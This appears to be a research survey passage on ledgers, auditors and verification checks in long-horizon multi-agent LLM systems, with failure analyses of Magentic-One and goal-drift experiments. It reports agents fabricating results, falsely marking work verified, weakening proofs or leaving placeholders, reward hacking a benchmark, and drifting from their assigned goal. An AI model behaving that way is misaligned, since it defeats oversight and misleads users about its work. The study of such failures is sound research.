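Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, apply a similar rule to long computer tasks. Their system, which researchers at Alibaba released in August 2026, keeps an audited task state, a record in which an item counts as done only after a separate agent has checked the result. Each round has four steps:

1. The orchestrator, called the manager, reads the user's request, the record and all earlier audit reports. It has no access to the computer, so it can't look at the screen, open files or run commands. It chooses an unfinished requirement and writes a subtask contract, which sets the goal, acceptance criteria and limits and cites relevant earlier evidence.
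2. A worker starts with a fresh context containing the request, the record, the contract and the audit reports that the contract cites. It works for up to 30 minutes, through either the graphical interface or the command line, and writes a report. The harness discards the rest of its history.
3. An auditor, also with a fresh context, reads the contract and the worker's report, then inspects the files, windows, logs or tests with read-only tools. It judges the subtask complete, incomplete or blocked, and separately judges the work clean, suspect or a violation.
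4. The manager updates the record from the audit report. It then writes another contract, declares the task done or blocked, or asks the user for information or permission.

The experiments allowed up to 25 rounds. In symbols, round *i* looks like this:

(*e*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ) = worker(*T*, *S*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ; *e*ᵢ₋₁)

*v*ᵢ = auditor(*T*, *S*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ; *e*ᵢ)

(*S*ᵢ₊₁, *q*ᵢ₊₁, *c*ᵢ₊₁) = manager(*T*, *S*ᵢ, *V*ᵢ)

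Here *T* is the request, *S* the record, *c* the contract, *e* the state of the computer, *o* the worker's report, *v* the audit report, *V* all audit reports so far and *q* the manager's decision. The auditor sees *o* but the manager does not, so a false claim in *o* can reach the record only if the auditor repeats it.

The record holds three types of entry. Requirements are objectives and constraints taken from the request, artifacts are outputs that a worker created or changed, and facts are details about the computer that later rounds need. The manager marks each entry as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted, and attaches a reference to the audit evidence. Every requirement starts as pending and can be marked completed only after a clean audit. The harness also monitors the workspace during the audit. If the auditor changes anything that matters to the task, the manager can't use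 its report to mark an entry as completed.

According to its README, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) keeps results that fail an audit as evidence but doesn't count them as progress, so the next worker can learn what went wrong without building on a rejected result.

### A document with 15 headings

In one WeaveBench task, an agent must use the word processor LibreOffice to make the heading styles in a document consistent. A line can look like a heading because it is large and bold but still have the wrong underlying style. Ma, Huang and colleagues compare two runs with the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus. The baseline agent edited the document's XML code directly and stopped once the headings looked right. It scored 0.00 because it hadn't used LibreOffice as instructed. In the LongHorizon-Harness run, the worker applied the styles in LibreOffice and rechecked the document page by page. The auditor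 then read the XML and confirmed that all 15 headings had the required style. That run scored 0.89.

Ma, Huang and colleagues present this as a case of auditing work that appears complete, but in their account the auditor had no false claim to reject. The worker had already followed the instructions, perhaps because the contract repeated them. The case therefore illustrates how an audit works but gives little evidence of its benefit.

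It also reveals a limit of the design. WeaveBench's judge, Claude Opus 4.7, can read the steps the agent took, while the auditor sees only the worker's report and the state of the computer afterwards. Suppose the worker had taken the baseline's shortcut and reported only that the headings were finished. A careful auditor might lead the manager to this invented record:

| Type | Entry | Before the round | After the audit |
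|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | All 15 headings have the required style | Pending | Completed |
| Requirement | The worker applies the styles in LibreOffice | Pending | Untrusted, since nothing in the file proves it |
| Artifact | The edited document | Not yet recorded | Untrusted |
| Fact | The document has 15 headings | Not yet recorded | Completed |

A less careful auditor would find 15 correct headings and pass everything. An auditor also can't tell that a worker overstepped, for example by opening a file it was supposed to leave alone, unless this left a trace.

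In another case, an audit corrected an error in a task on Airflow, a program that schedules data jobs. A worker had to save a screenshot of the Gantt view, a timeline, but saved a different view under the right file name. A check that only looked for the file would have passed it. The auditor noticed the mismatch, and the manager sent another worker to capture the correct view.

### Which scores have a matched baseline?

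Ma, Huang and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks. WeaveBench has 114 tasks that need both a graphical interface and the command line, and an agent passes a task if it scores at least 0.8. Terminal-Bench 2.1 uses only the command line. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 desktop workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours.

| Benchmark and model | Baseline | LongHorizon-Harness | Matched baseline? |
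|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | Yes, both runs used Claude Code |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | Yes, both used Claude Code |
| OSWorld 2.0, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | No, the baseline had no command line |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | No, for the same reason |

The WeaveBench gain is the most convincing, at 92 passes against 59, a difference of 29 percentage points with a margin of error of about 12. The average score rose by less, from 0.702 to 0.835, so part of the jump comes from tasks that moved from just below the pass mark to just above it. In the desktop domain, the pass rate rose while the average score fell slightly. The setup also included a new tool for saving screenshots, which some tasks require as evidence. Ma, Huang and colleagues don't say whether the baseline had this tool.

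On Terminal-Bench, agents made three attempts at each task, and successes rose from 186 to 206 out of 267, a gain of about 7.5 percentage points. The margin of error is about as large. It was calculated as if all attempts were independent, which they aren't, but it suggests that the result is borderline.

Results varied by task type, although some groups are small. Success rose from 59% to 89% in system administration but fell from 79% to 67% in data science and from 92% to 75% in mathematics. An auditor can confirm that a program is installed or a service is running, but it can't check a hidden accuracy threshold. If the manager has misread the task, the audit may produce what Ma, Huang and colleagues call a "confidently verified wrong answer". All three roles normally used the same model, so the auditor might well share the worker's misunderstanding.

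On OSWorld, the number of completed tasks rose from three to nine, but the two agents had different tools. The baseline is the benchmark's official result for an agent that performs one action at a time in the graphical interface. LongHorizon-Harness could also run shell commands, which may be a much easier way to process files. The README labels this baseline "Claude Code" and says every row uses the same execution backend, which conflicts with the paper.

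The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 are also inconsistent. The paper's abstract gives 20.0% and 34.3%, while its results table gives 20.6% and 35.3%. The individual task scores match the table, with 7 and 12 full passes out of 34, whereas the abstract's percentages would fit 35 tasks. LongHorizon-Harness fully passed eight tasks that the other system did not, but lost three that the other system fully passed, scoring zero on two of them. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 23% of the time.

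WeaveBench's 17 game tasks are a better test of whether the design helps a strong model. Opus 4.7's average on them rose from 0.680 to 0.809. It improved on 12 tasks and did slightly worse on five.

### Is it the audit that helps?

These results don't show whether checking entries helps, because Ma, Huang and colleagues report no ablation that separates the effects of the record, the auditor and the fresh context. The WeaveBench comparison, which they say isolates the contribution of the task-state layer, tests all three together, along with a manager that divides the work into small subtasks. The system also used 2.3 times as many tokens as the baseline on WeaveBench, so extra computation may explain some of the gain there. That explanation doesn't fit Terminal-Bench, where the system used fewer tokens.

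The published cases suggest that different parts of the system matter in different tasks. In one case, the baseline kept returning for more than 400 steps to an unresponsive dialog box in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. LongHorizon-Harness recorded the failure and the missing evidence, and later workers collected that evidence, raising the score from 0.59 to 0.92. A record and a fresh context might have been enough here, even without an auditor.

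In another task, the agent had to take screenshots of a spreadsheet's errors before repairing them. The baseline repaired them too early and scored 0.45. The manager in LongHorizon-Harness kept the missing screenshots in the record as a pending requirement, so the next worker took them before making the repair, and the run scored 0.87.

A direct test of the audit would keep the manager, the record and the fresh contexts but let the worker's report update the record without an audit. It would also need to count how often the auditor rejects good work and how often it approves bad work. The first mistake wastes a round, and the second may do more harm than having no auditor, since the manager has been told to trust the result. Until someone runs such a test, a developer who adds an auditor to a system like Magentic-One can't assume a gain close to 29 points.

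The comparison should also count the actions used for checking. *Beyond Memory* (2026), which uses LongHorizon-Harness as a baseline for a different method, counts each of the auditor's queries to the environment against the same action budget as the worker's actions. If that budget is fixed, each query leaves one fewer action for the task.

### What a checker sees, and when

LongHorizon-Harness lets the auditor read the worker's report, which helps the auditor find the right files but may also bias it. *StateAct* (2026) avoids this risk. When its main agent tries to finish, a separate checker receives only the user's exact instruction and access to the machine, not the agent's plan, history or reasons for stopping. The checker has to find the real output itself, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If it rejects the result, the agent gets up to three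 rounds to fix the problem.

Checking results against the user's exact instruction, as StateAct does, also protects against a bad paraphrase. An auditor that checks them against a contract can approve a subtask that the manager misunderstood. LongHorizon-Harness gives its auditor both the instruction and the contract, but the contract sets the acceptance criteria.

StateAct's check comes only at the end, when a false belief from an early step may already have affected every later step. *StructAgent* (2026) checks more often, testing milestones whenever control returns to the planner and again when the planner reports that the task is done. For some milestones, the verifier can run a specific test, such as searching a file for a phrase or recalculating a value, instead of judging from a screenshot.

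### Two other ways to protect a record

Cao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechMath Agent Team*, restrict who can write to the ledger. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *StateM*, prevent an agent from moving to the next phase of its work until it has passed certain checks. The three designs protect different things:

| | LongHorizon-Harness | MechMath | StateM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes the record? | The manager, based on audit reports | The orchestrator, under fixed rules | The harness, when the agent asks to change phase |
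| What has to happen first? | A clean audit | The entry meets set structural conditions | The current phase's exit checks pass |
| Who examines the work? | An auditor, every round | Verifier agents, and a proof checker for formal proofs | A program, a person, another model or the agent itself |
| Has the team tested this safeguard alone? | No | No | No |

### MechMath: only the orchestrator writes

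MechMath is a team of agents for mathematical research. Its ledger records each task's identifier, description, responsible agent and status. Only the orchestrator can change these fields. Software checks that the fields are complete, that every pending task has an owner and that the cause of every blocked task can be traced.

Cao and colleagues argue that this stops agents from using vague language to invent progress. It does stop a worker from marking its own proof as finished. But the rules govern only the form of an entry, and the orchestrator passes workers' files to the next agent without reading them. An entry that follows every rule can still be false if a verifier agent approves a proof with a gap.

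The stronger protection comes from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. An agent could still get around this check by weakening a theorem until it is easy to prove, or by leaving a placeholder for part of the proof. MechMath therefore stores a snapshot of each theorem to detect changes and searches the code for placeholders. A separate agent also compares the Lean version of the theorem with the original before work on the proof begins.

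In one project, the agents proved that every non-negative integer is the sum of a triangular, a pentagonal and a heptagonal number. The first Lean version treated too much of the computer calculation as an axiom, and the reviewing agent sent it back. The final version has more than 3,500 lines and still depends on two assumptions, one of which is the result of a separate computation.

None of this measures what the ledger contributes. Cao and colleagues report 11 solved problems in two months (ten, according to their conclusion), most with human mathematicians involved. Lean fully checked only some of the proofs. They include no baseline and did not test the system without the ledger or with a ledger that workers could edit.

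### StateM: no next phase until the checks pass

StateM has one agent and no orchestrator. A file called a runbook divides the work into phases, such as planning, carrying out the plan, reviewing and handing over. When the agent asks to move on, the harness confirms that the runbook allows the move and runs the current phase's exit checks. It records the new phase only if they pass. Otherwise the agent stays in its current phase and can see which check failed.

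Checking entries before they enter the record helped in a task to set up a web server that publishes files whenever someone pushes changes through Git. GPT-5.5 could do each part of the task but failed all five attempts in the public reference results. With StateM, it had to clone the project, make a change, push it and fetch the published page before it could hand over the work. It succeeded in all five attempts.

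Other checks are weaker. Qin and colleagues distinguish tests that the harness runs from decisions by a person, reviews by another model, and checklists that the agent fills in itself, which they acknowledge are only self-attestation. In their example runbook, most of the checks are checklists with items such as "Tests or verification were run". The harness itself tests only whether a progress file exists and isn't empty, so an agent could pass with a file full of false claims.

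On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 92.1% with StateM, compared with 83.1% in an earlier public submission. Qin and colleagues didn't rerun that baseline with the same version of the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.3% with the same runbook, compared with a published 84.9%. The 95.3% falls to 93.3% if all nine trials flagged for possible reward hacking (exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task) count as failures.

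Qin and colleagues also developed the runbook on this benchmark, so it contains both lessons from earlier failures and a procedure for tracking progress. Some of those lessons may concern the grader. In tasks on inserting DNA, for example, the grader requires a convention that the instructions don't mention, and they acknowledge that repeated feedback can lead the runbook to reproduce it. On one such task, successes rose from zero in five attempts to five in five.

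GPT-5.6 Luna scored 85.4% with StateM and 83.1% with LongHorizon-Harness, against a published reference of 76.7%. The comparison is rough, because neither team ran its own control with that model and the settings may differ. But LongHorizon-Harness, which has a separate auditor, showed no advantage over StateM, which uses a single agent with a runbook tuned to the benchmark.

StateM's gains are smaller where Qin and colleagues ran their own baseline and didn't adapt the runbook to the tasks or model being tested. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 82.7% without StateM and 82.0% with the runbook developed for GPT-5.5. It reached 88.1% only after they used the same benchmark to revise the runbook for it. On BusinessBench, a set of office and software tasks, they wrote runbooks using one group of tasks and tested them on another. The average score across six kinds of task rose from 84.7% to 85.2%.

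The average change was small, but results varied widely between kinds of task. On the second group of tasks, budget approvals and machine operations together improved by 10 points, so the other four kinds must have fallen by about 4 points on average. Over both groups combined, code restructuring fell by about 3 points and updating an online shop's stock by about 4. Qin and colleagues conclude that the first runbooks for these two kinds of task put their checks in the wrong places. The one for code restructuring put too much weight on keeping old code compatible and didn't make sure that the agent had finished the required changes.

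## Where do systems with ledgers still go wrong?

Magentic-One's orchestrator has to judge at every step whether the team is repeating itself. Even so, repetition was the most common problem that Fourney and colleagues found in the system's logs. Later studies of individual runs suggest this happens because the orchestrator often notices a loop but then retries the failed approach or keeps the false belief that led to the loop.

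### What Magentic-One's logs contained

Fourney and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyze their logs because reading them by hand would have taken too long. For each task in their validation sets for GAIA, AssistantBench and WebArena, GPT-4o condensed the log into a post-mortem on the root cause of failure and any contributing factors, then gave the post-mortem a few descriptive labels. Starting from a random sample of 200 logs, it merged similar labels over several rounds, then applied the final list to every post-mortem.

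The most common label was for agents repeating unproductive actions without changing their strategy. For example, WebSurfer reran failing searches with the same wording, and the orchestrator kept workers on an approach that didn't work. The second most common was insufficient verification, as when the orchestrator declared a task complete without checking that the result met the user's criteria. Inefficient navigation was third and especially common on WebArena, where agents clicked through menus and tabs without finding the right page.

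In the paper's appendix, the third most common problem is instead that agents ignored tools or data they could have used. The appendix ranks the labels by how often they appeared in the samples GPT-4o derived them from, which may explain the difference.

The ranking is only a rough guide. Fourney and colleagues report no human check of the labels, and some of the examples look doubtful. In one, two agents open order histories at the same time, although Magentic-One's orchestrator directs one worker at a time. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that language models acting as judges can disagree about why a run failed even when given identical inputs.

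The ledger may also make repetition easier to find than missing checks. If the orchestrator writes that the team is in a loop, GPT-4o can find that statement in the log, but there is no such statement when nobody makes a check.

### The postal-rates run

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, print a condensed record of one failed Magentic-One run. The user wanted to know whether FedEx, DHL or the United States Postal Service (USPS) was the cheapest way to mail a DVD from Hartford, Connecticut, to Colombia. These are the main events:

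| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The orchestrator tells WebSurfer to look up DHL's rates. |
| 8 | WebSurfer opens FedEx's rate calculator instead and returns an empty form. |
| 9 | The orchestrator records that the team has gathered the information for FedEx. |
| 37–38 | The orchestrator finds that the team has stalled and makes a new plan: use the USPS calculator. |
| 46 | WebSurfer opens the USPS calculator, which has the United States as its default destination. |
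| 50–66 | WebSurfer clicks "International" twice, enters a Hartford postcode and clicks the country field twice, but never selects Colombia. |
| 67 | The orchestrator records a loop and no progress. |
| 68–69 | It makes another plan: retry the USPS calculator from scratch. |
| 73 | WebSurfer searches for the calculator again. The run ends without a rate from any carrier. |

The first error was the false entry at step 9, since nobody had read a FedEx rate. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues write that every later turn builds on that belief, but in their own record, later ledgers list FedEx as only partly explored and its form as partly filled in, so the orchestrator had partly corrected the entry. The second error was that it never followed through on the correction. The plan at step 38 covers only USPS, at least in the condensed version, so a working calculator would still have supplied only one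 of the three prices.

The other problem was how the system responded to the loop. The orchestrator detected that WebSurfer was stuck, and the system replanned as designed. But the new plan sent WebSurfer back to the same calculator, with no reason to expect that Colombia would be easier to select this time.

Detecting the stall was still useful. WebSurfer took seven actions under the first USPS plan, and without the stall counter it might have kept clicking until the run reached its limit. Restarting can also help if a page has loaded badly. But detection only frees up the remaining time and money. The team benefits if the orchestrator can then identify what failed (here, the country field) and find another route, such as downloading a table of postal prices for FileSurfer to read.

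Magentic-One's design makes it needlessly hard to avoid repeating mistakes. Each new plan clears the workers' contexts, so WebSurfer started the retry without its record of the failed clicks. The task ledger also has no list of failed approaches. The orchestrator can note a failure among the facts, but it isn't required to, and no program compares the new plan with the old one.

### New plans that keep the old mistake

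The postal-rates run fits a wider pattern. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, including 29 of Magentic-One. They had Claude read each run in full and record where the error entered, how it spread, whether anything in the run contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one of those 19, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

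An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs. This happened in 41% of runs with Magentic-One and 25% of runs with CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager assembles a team of experts for each task. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Magentic-One's ledger, which flags loops. The systems responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but was still based on the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

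Restoring an agent to an earlier point in its run wouldn't necessarily help. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. They judged that an independent checker that read the unused evidence could have detected the error in 74% of runs, compared with 40% for a rule about stalls. Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards, so the percentages are estimates of how often each one could have detected the error, not how often it would have saved the run.

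Claude's records may also contain mistakes, and Wang and colleagues haven't yet had people check a sample. They did compare the step where Claude said each error began with existing human labels. The two were within one step in 66% of the short CaptainAgent runs but only 45% of the longer Magentic-One runs. The human annotators had answered a slightly different question, so exact agreement isn't the right standard.

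### Which agent was at fault?

The human labels come from Who&When, a dataset that Zhang, Yin and colleagues released in 2025 with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. It contains 184 failed runs on GAIA and AssistantBench questions, 58 by Magentic-One (listed as "hand-crafted" in the dataset) and 126 by CaptainAgent. For each run, annotators named the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the step that would have prevented the failure if corrected.

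In the postal-rates run, the failure was attributed to WebSurfer at step 8 because it returned nothing useful. That is defensible, since WebSurfer had ignored its instruction. But the orchestrator then recorded an empty form as information gathered, when it could still have sent WebSurfer back. Under a different definition of fault, the orchestrator could be responsible instead.

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive failure as the first one from which the run never recovers. In one Magentic-One run, Who&When's annotators blamed WebSurfer for failing to open some documents at step 3. Barke and colleagues found that the orchestrator recovered from this by replanning and switching to FileSurfer. They placed the decisive failure at step 33, where FileSurfer tried to read a file at a path that didn't exist.

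Their benchmark covers 170 failed runs, 44 of them by Magentic-One. People labelled all of them by hand, and on a sample of 30, the annotators' agreement was close to perfect (a mean kappa of 0.89, where 1 is complete agreement). The Magentic-One runs failed for these reasons, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Decisive failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent misread a result from a tool or another agent | 15 | 34.1% |
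| A safety filter or a website's access rules blocked the agent | 9 | 20.5% |
| An agent didn't follow its instructions or the plan | 8 | 18.2% |
| An agent invented or left out information | 4 | 9.1% |
| An agent misunderstood the user's goal | 4 | 9.1% |
| The team had no tool for the job | 3 | 6.8% |
| A connection or service failed | 1 | 2.3% |

The most common category is misreading a result, as the orchestrator did at step 9 of the postal-rates run. WebSurfer and FileSurfer can misread results too, so the 34.1% doesn't measure the orchestrator's errors alone.

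Barke and colleagues also marked every failure along the way, including those from which the agents recovered. They found 295 in the 44 runs, or almost seven per run. In one run, which had 22 failures, WebSurfer failed ten times to find information for the date the user had specified. The orchestrator then turned to contacting someone by email, which the annotators considered a poor strategy, and they marked the same fault at least seven more times in later steps. Early agents in Anthropic's research system were persistent in a similar way to Magentic-One, searching endlessly for sources that didn't exist.

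MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), covers more systems. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 traces from seven frameworks into 14 types of failure. The types fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the result. Experts developed the types by reading traces, and a language model then applied them at scale, according to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026).

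Wang and colleagues labeled their own 95 runs with MAST's failure types, averaging about three types per run. Two verification faults were among the most common. Verification was missing or incomplete in 44 runs and incorrect in 44, and some runs may have had both faults. Steps were repeated in 33 runs. Repetition and weak checking were also the two most common labels in Microsoft's 2024 analysis, although most of the 95 runs came from a different system.

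A developer can't tell from the label "incorrect verification" what to fix. Wang and colleagues traced the 44 cases with this label to 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six garbled handoffs, four misread results and two faulty task descriptions. A verifier that checked the source of every fact might have caught the fabrications, but it would have approved a well-sourced answer to the wrong question.

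These studies' evidence on Magentic-One is also not fully independent, because Barke and colleagues' 44 runs, Wang and colleagues' 29 and the postal-rates run all come from the same 58 runs in Who&When.

### When the ledger call itself failed

While annotating those 58 runs, Wang and colleagues also found that many ended in the same way, which the labels don't show. The orchestrator requested a new progress ledger, and the model provider's content filter, which blocks requests it classes as unsafe, returned an error. The error stopped the orchestrator, and the script running the experiment then printed a "final answer" that no agent had given.

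A text search of the logs from all 184 runs found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. Of the 26 runs with the crash, 25 ended with such an answer. The crash count doesn't depend on Claude's judgement, because the search only matched text.

Who&When's annotators held the orchestrator responsible for four of the 25 runs with a made-up answer, and another agent, mostly WebSurfer, for the other 21. Those labels could be right, since WebSurfer may well have made a serious mistake before the crash. But the crash removed any chance to recover, and nobody knows how many runs would have done so. A count of which agents cause failures should report these runs separately. That leaves 33 Magentic-One runs for the original question, or 32 without the crashed run that produced no answer.

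Barke and colleagues describe one run in which the crash probably wasn't decisive. The orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and built its plan on that assumption. A safety filter blocked the run at step 51, and an unsupported answer followed. Their annotators treated the false assumption as the cause and the block as a later symptom. Barke and colleagues attribute the answer to the orchestrator, whereas Wang and colleagues trace answers of this kind to the script.

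The crash also affects research on automatic fault-finding, because researchers use Who&When to score their methods. A method that blames WebSurfer for a run that the content filter ended can still count as correct. In tests by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, methods often named the right agent but missed the right step. GPT-4o, given each full Magentic-One log, named the right agent 59.8% of the time but the right step only 6.9%. Their own method reached 67.8% for the agent and 34.5% for the step. Each test had only 29 Magentic-One runs, so a single run changes a test's score by 3.4 points.

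For a system with a progress ledger, the crash reveals a practical weakness. The orchestrator reads the conversation again each time it fills in the ledger, so a passage that triggers the filter can stop the run even after a worker has handled it safely. More ledger calls mean more chances for this to happen. If each call independently had a probability *p* of triggering the filter, a run with *n* calls would crash with probability

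1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The median Magentic-One run in the dataset has about 33 steps, and the postal-rates run mostly takes four steps per round, which suggests roughly eight ledger calls per run. If each call had about a 7% chance of stopping the run, 44% of runs would stop (1 − 0.93⁸). This estimate treats the calls as independent, which they aren't, because the same text stays in the conversation. The rate may also be specific to the provider and settings that produced these 58 runs. A harness could reduce the damage by removing the offending passage and asking again, or at least by reporting the crash instead of printing an answer.

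### Ledgers that the program cannot read

A ledger call can also succeed but return output the harness can't use. The progress ledger must be in JSON, a structured text format, so the harness can extract the name of the next worker and the answers that control the loop. Large models rarely have trouble giving five short answers in a fixed format, but smaller models may.

The clearest account is *Microsoft Agent Framework の Magentic を頑張って動かしてみた ( C# ver 1.5.0 での確認 )*, in which a Japanese developer ran the framework with gpt-oss-20b, a small open OpenAI model, on their own computer. The developer reports that the manager could write a plan and submit it for review, but many runs stopped soon afterwards. One cause was broken JSON in the progress ledger, so the framework could not determine which worker should act next.

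The developer fixed this by forcing the manager's ledger output into a fixed schema that required all five answers, each with a reason, and allowed only the names of the three real workers. The ledgers became stable, but runs still failed because the framework hadn't declared a type of message that the manager needed to send. A correction for that separate fault appeared in the framework's code in May.

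The developer worked around the framework fault and also changed what the manager could see. He or she put confirmed tool results back into the shared conversation, along with a list of facts still missing and an instruction not to declare the request satisfied without them. In each of three test runs, every worker carried out its lookup once. Two runs produced a final answer, and the third reached its round limit while the manager was replanning.

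Three runs can't establish a success rate, but they do show that a ledger can be well formed and still have the wrong content. A schema can ensure that the manager names a real worker, but not that it chooses the right one or notices that the work is finished. A schema also can't improve what the tools return. The user had asked about the area around Tokyo Station, but the sightseeing tool returned places such as Ueno and Asakusa, so the final suggestions included them too.

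Format errors affect systems without ledgers as well. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for comparing multi-agent methods, examined AgentVerse running on the small model Qwen-2.5-14B. One step in AgentVerse requires a list of agents in an exact format. Format errors accounted for 53% of its failures on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and 57% on a mathematics benchmark. A developer who moves an orchestrator to a cheaper model should therefore check how often its ledgers are readable before judging how well it plans.

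### What counts of failures cannot show

All the trace studies above start from runs that failed, or mostly failed. They can show how common a problem is among failures, but it may be just as common among successes.

Repetition is a good example. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's types to both successful and failed runs of its own investigation agents. With Gemini-3-Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. If half of all runs succeed, the chance that a run with repeated steps succeeds is

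0.71 × 0.5 / (0.71 × 0.5 + 0.59 × 0.5) = 55%,

which is slightly better than the average run. Some repetition is probably just part of exploring a problem. These agents aren't Magentic-One, whose repeated clicks in the postal-rates run were plainly useless, but the figures show why a high count alone doesn't make repetition a cause of failure.

Selecting only failures also makes recovery look worse than it is. Suppose 100 runs get stuck and a new plan rescues 40 of them. A dataset of failures would leave out those 40 and keep the 60 in which the new plan didn't work. Wang and colleagues found that no response fully removed the error, which is close to what anyone would expect from failed runs even if replanning often works. Their finding helps describe how replanning fails, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

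Comparisons between systems have a similar problem. Barke and colleagues counted 295 failures in 44 Magentic-One runs but only 52 in 39 runs of a single agent on retail tasks, although the median run lengths were similar, at 33 and 36 steps. The difference in failures could come entirely from the tasks, because the retail agent had a fixed set of tools for looking up and changing orders, while Magentic-One had to work on the open web.

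Magentic-One's own error analysis also leaves the ledger's effect on repetition unclear. Repetition could be the most common error because the ledger does little to prevent it, or because the ledger prevents many loops but the remaining ones still outnumber every other type of error. Applying the same error labels to the full and simple orchestrators' logs from the 2024 ablation, including successful runs, would show whether the team with ledgers repeated itself less.

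## Does a ledger keep the agent on the user's objective?

The studies of failed runs explain why agents gave wrong answers, but an agent can pursue the user's objective and still fail. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building browser games from written specifications. A language model that reviewed the logs judged that 99.7% of GPT-6.1 Sol's sampled operations served the task, yet its games averaged 64.7 out of 100 on functional tests.

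An agent can also complete a task by taking steps the user would have refused, and this still counts as a success in a completion score. So even if the ledgers alone accounted for the 31% drop that Fourney and colleagues measured, that wouldn't show that the ledgers kept the agents on the user's objective.

### A condition restated thirty times

A simple example with invented numbers illustrates the argument for ledgers. A user asks for a survey of last month's papers and says the agent must not pay for anything. The orchestrator restates the task each time it instructs a worker, and each restatement keeps this condition with probability 0.98. If the orchestrator works from its own previous restatement, a dropped condition stays lost, so the probability that it survives *n* restatements is 0.98ⁿ, or about 0.55 after thirty. If the orchestrator rereads the original request each time, the thirtieth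 restatement is as likely to include the condition as the first.

The difference grows when a request has several conditions and all of them have to survive:

| Restatements | One condition, each restatement based on the last | Five conditions, each restatement based on the last | Five conditions, original reread each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
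| 30 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

With or without rereading, the chance that at least one of the thirty instructions omits the payment condition is 45%. Rereading shortens the omission, because the next instruction usually restores the condition. On average, 0.6 of the thirty instructions lack it with rereading, compared with about 7.7 in the chain. Rereading should therefore help most when the damage builds up slowly, as when a survey grows into a catalogue of the whole field, and less against an unwanted payment, which a single bad instruction can cause.

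### When the ledger itself is wrong

The model also treats each slip as independent, which makes ledgers look more effective than they are. If the orchestrator misreads the request when it writes the ledger, it repeats the mistake every time it rereads the ledger. For example, it might take "last month" to mean the past thirty days and list that among the given facts.

Suppose the orchestrator has a 0.9 chance of recording a condition correctly. An instruction based on that record then has a 0.88 chance (0.9 × 0.98) of including the correct condition at every step, while in a chain with the same starting point the chance falls to 0.49 after thirty restatements. Rereading the record cannot raise the chance above 0.9. Storing the user's exact words keeps the correct condition available, but the same model has to interpret them at each step and may make the same mistake every time.

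Misreadings happen in systems with ledgers, though they were decisive in only four of the 44 failed Magentic-One runs that Barke and colleagues examined.

The user's exact words can also go out of date. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) reports a benchmark in which a simulated user edits the request during the conversation and never restates the final version. Agents did worse than in a control with the same number of turns, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. In tasks that required function calls, a common error was putting the user's new value in the wrong field. A ledger that lists each condition separately, along with whatever depends on it, might prevent this, but one that stores only the opening message would not.

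### Drifting with the goal in view

In the restatement model, the agent loses part of the request. In the best-known experiments on goal drift, however, the agent departs from the goal even though the goal stays in its context the whole time.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and stakeholder emails that favoured the opposite goal, though none directly told it to change. The two goals called for different stocks, so the researchers used the agent's purchases to measure drift. An agent that put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure had a drift score of 0.2. They ran each condition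 with 20 random seeds.

When the prompt only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the lower-emissions goal. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal, scoring above 0.9. Drift fell significantly in every case when a more forceful prompt called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other.

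In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a set target, then return to cutting emissions. Most models drifted more the longer the profit phase lasted, even with the forceful prompt. They were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with a profit phase of more than 90,000 tokens.

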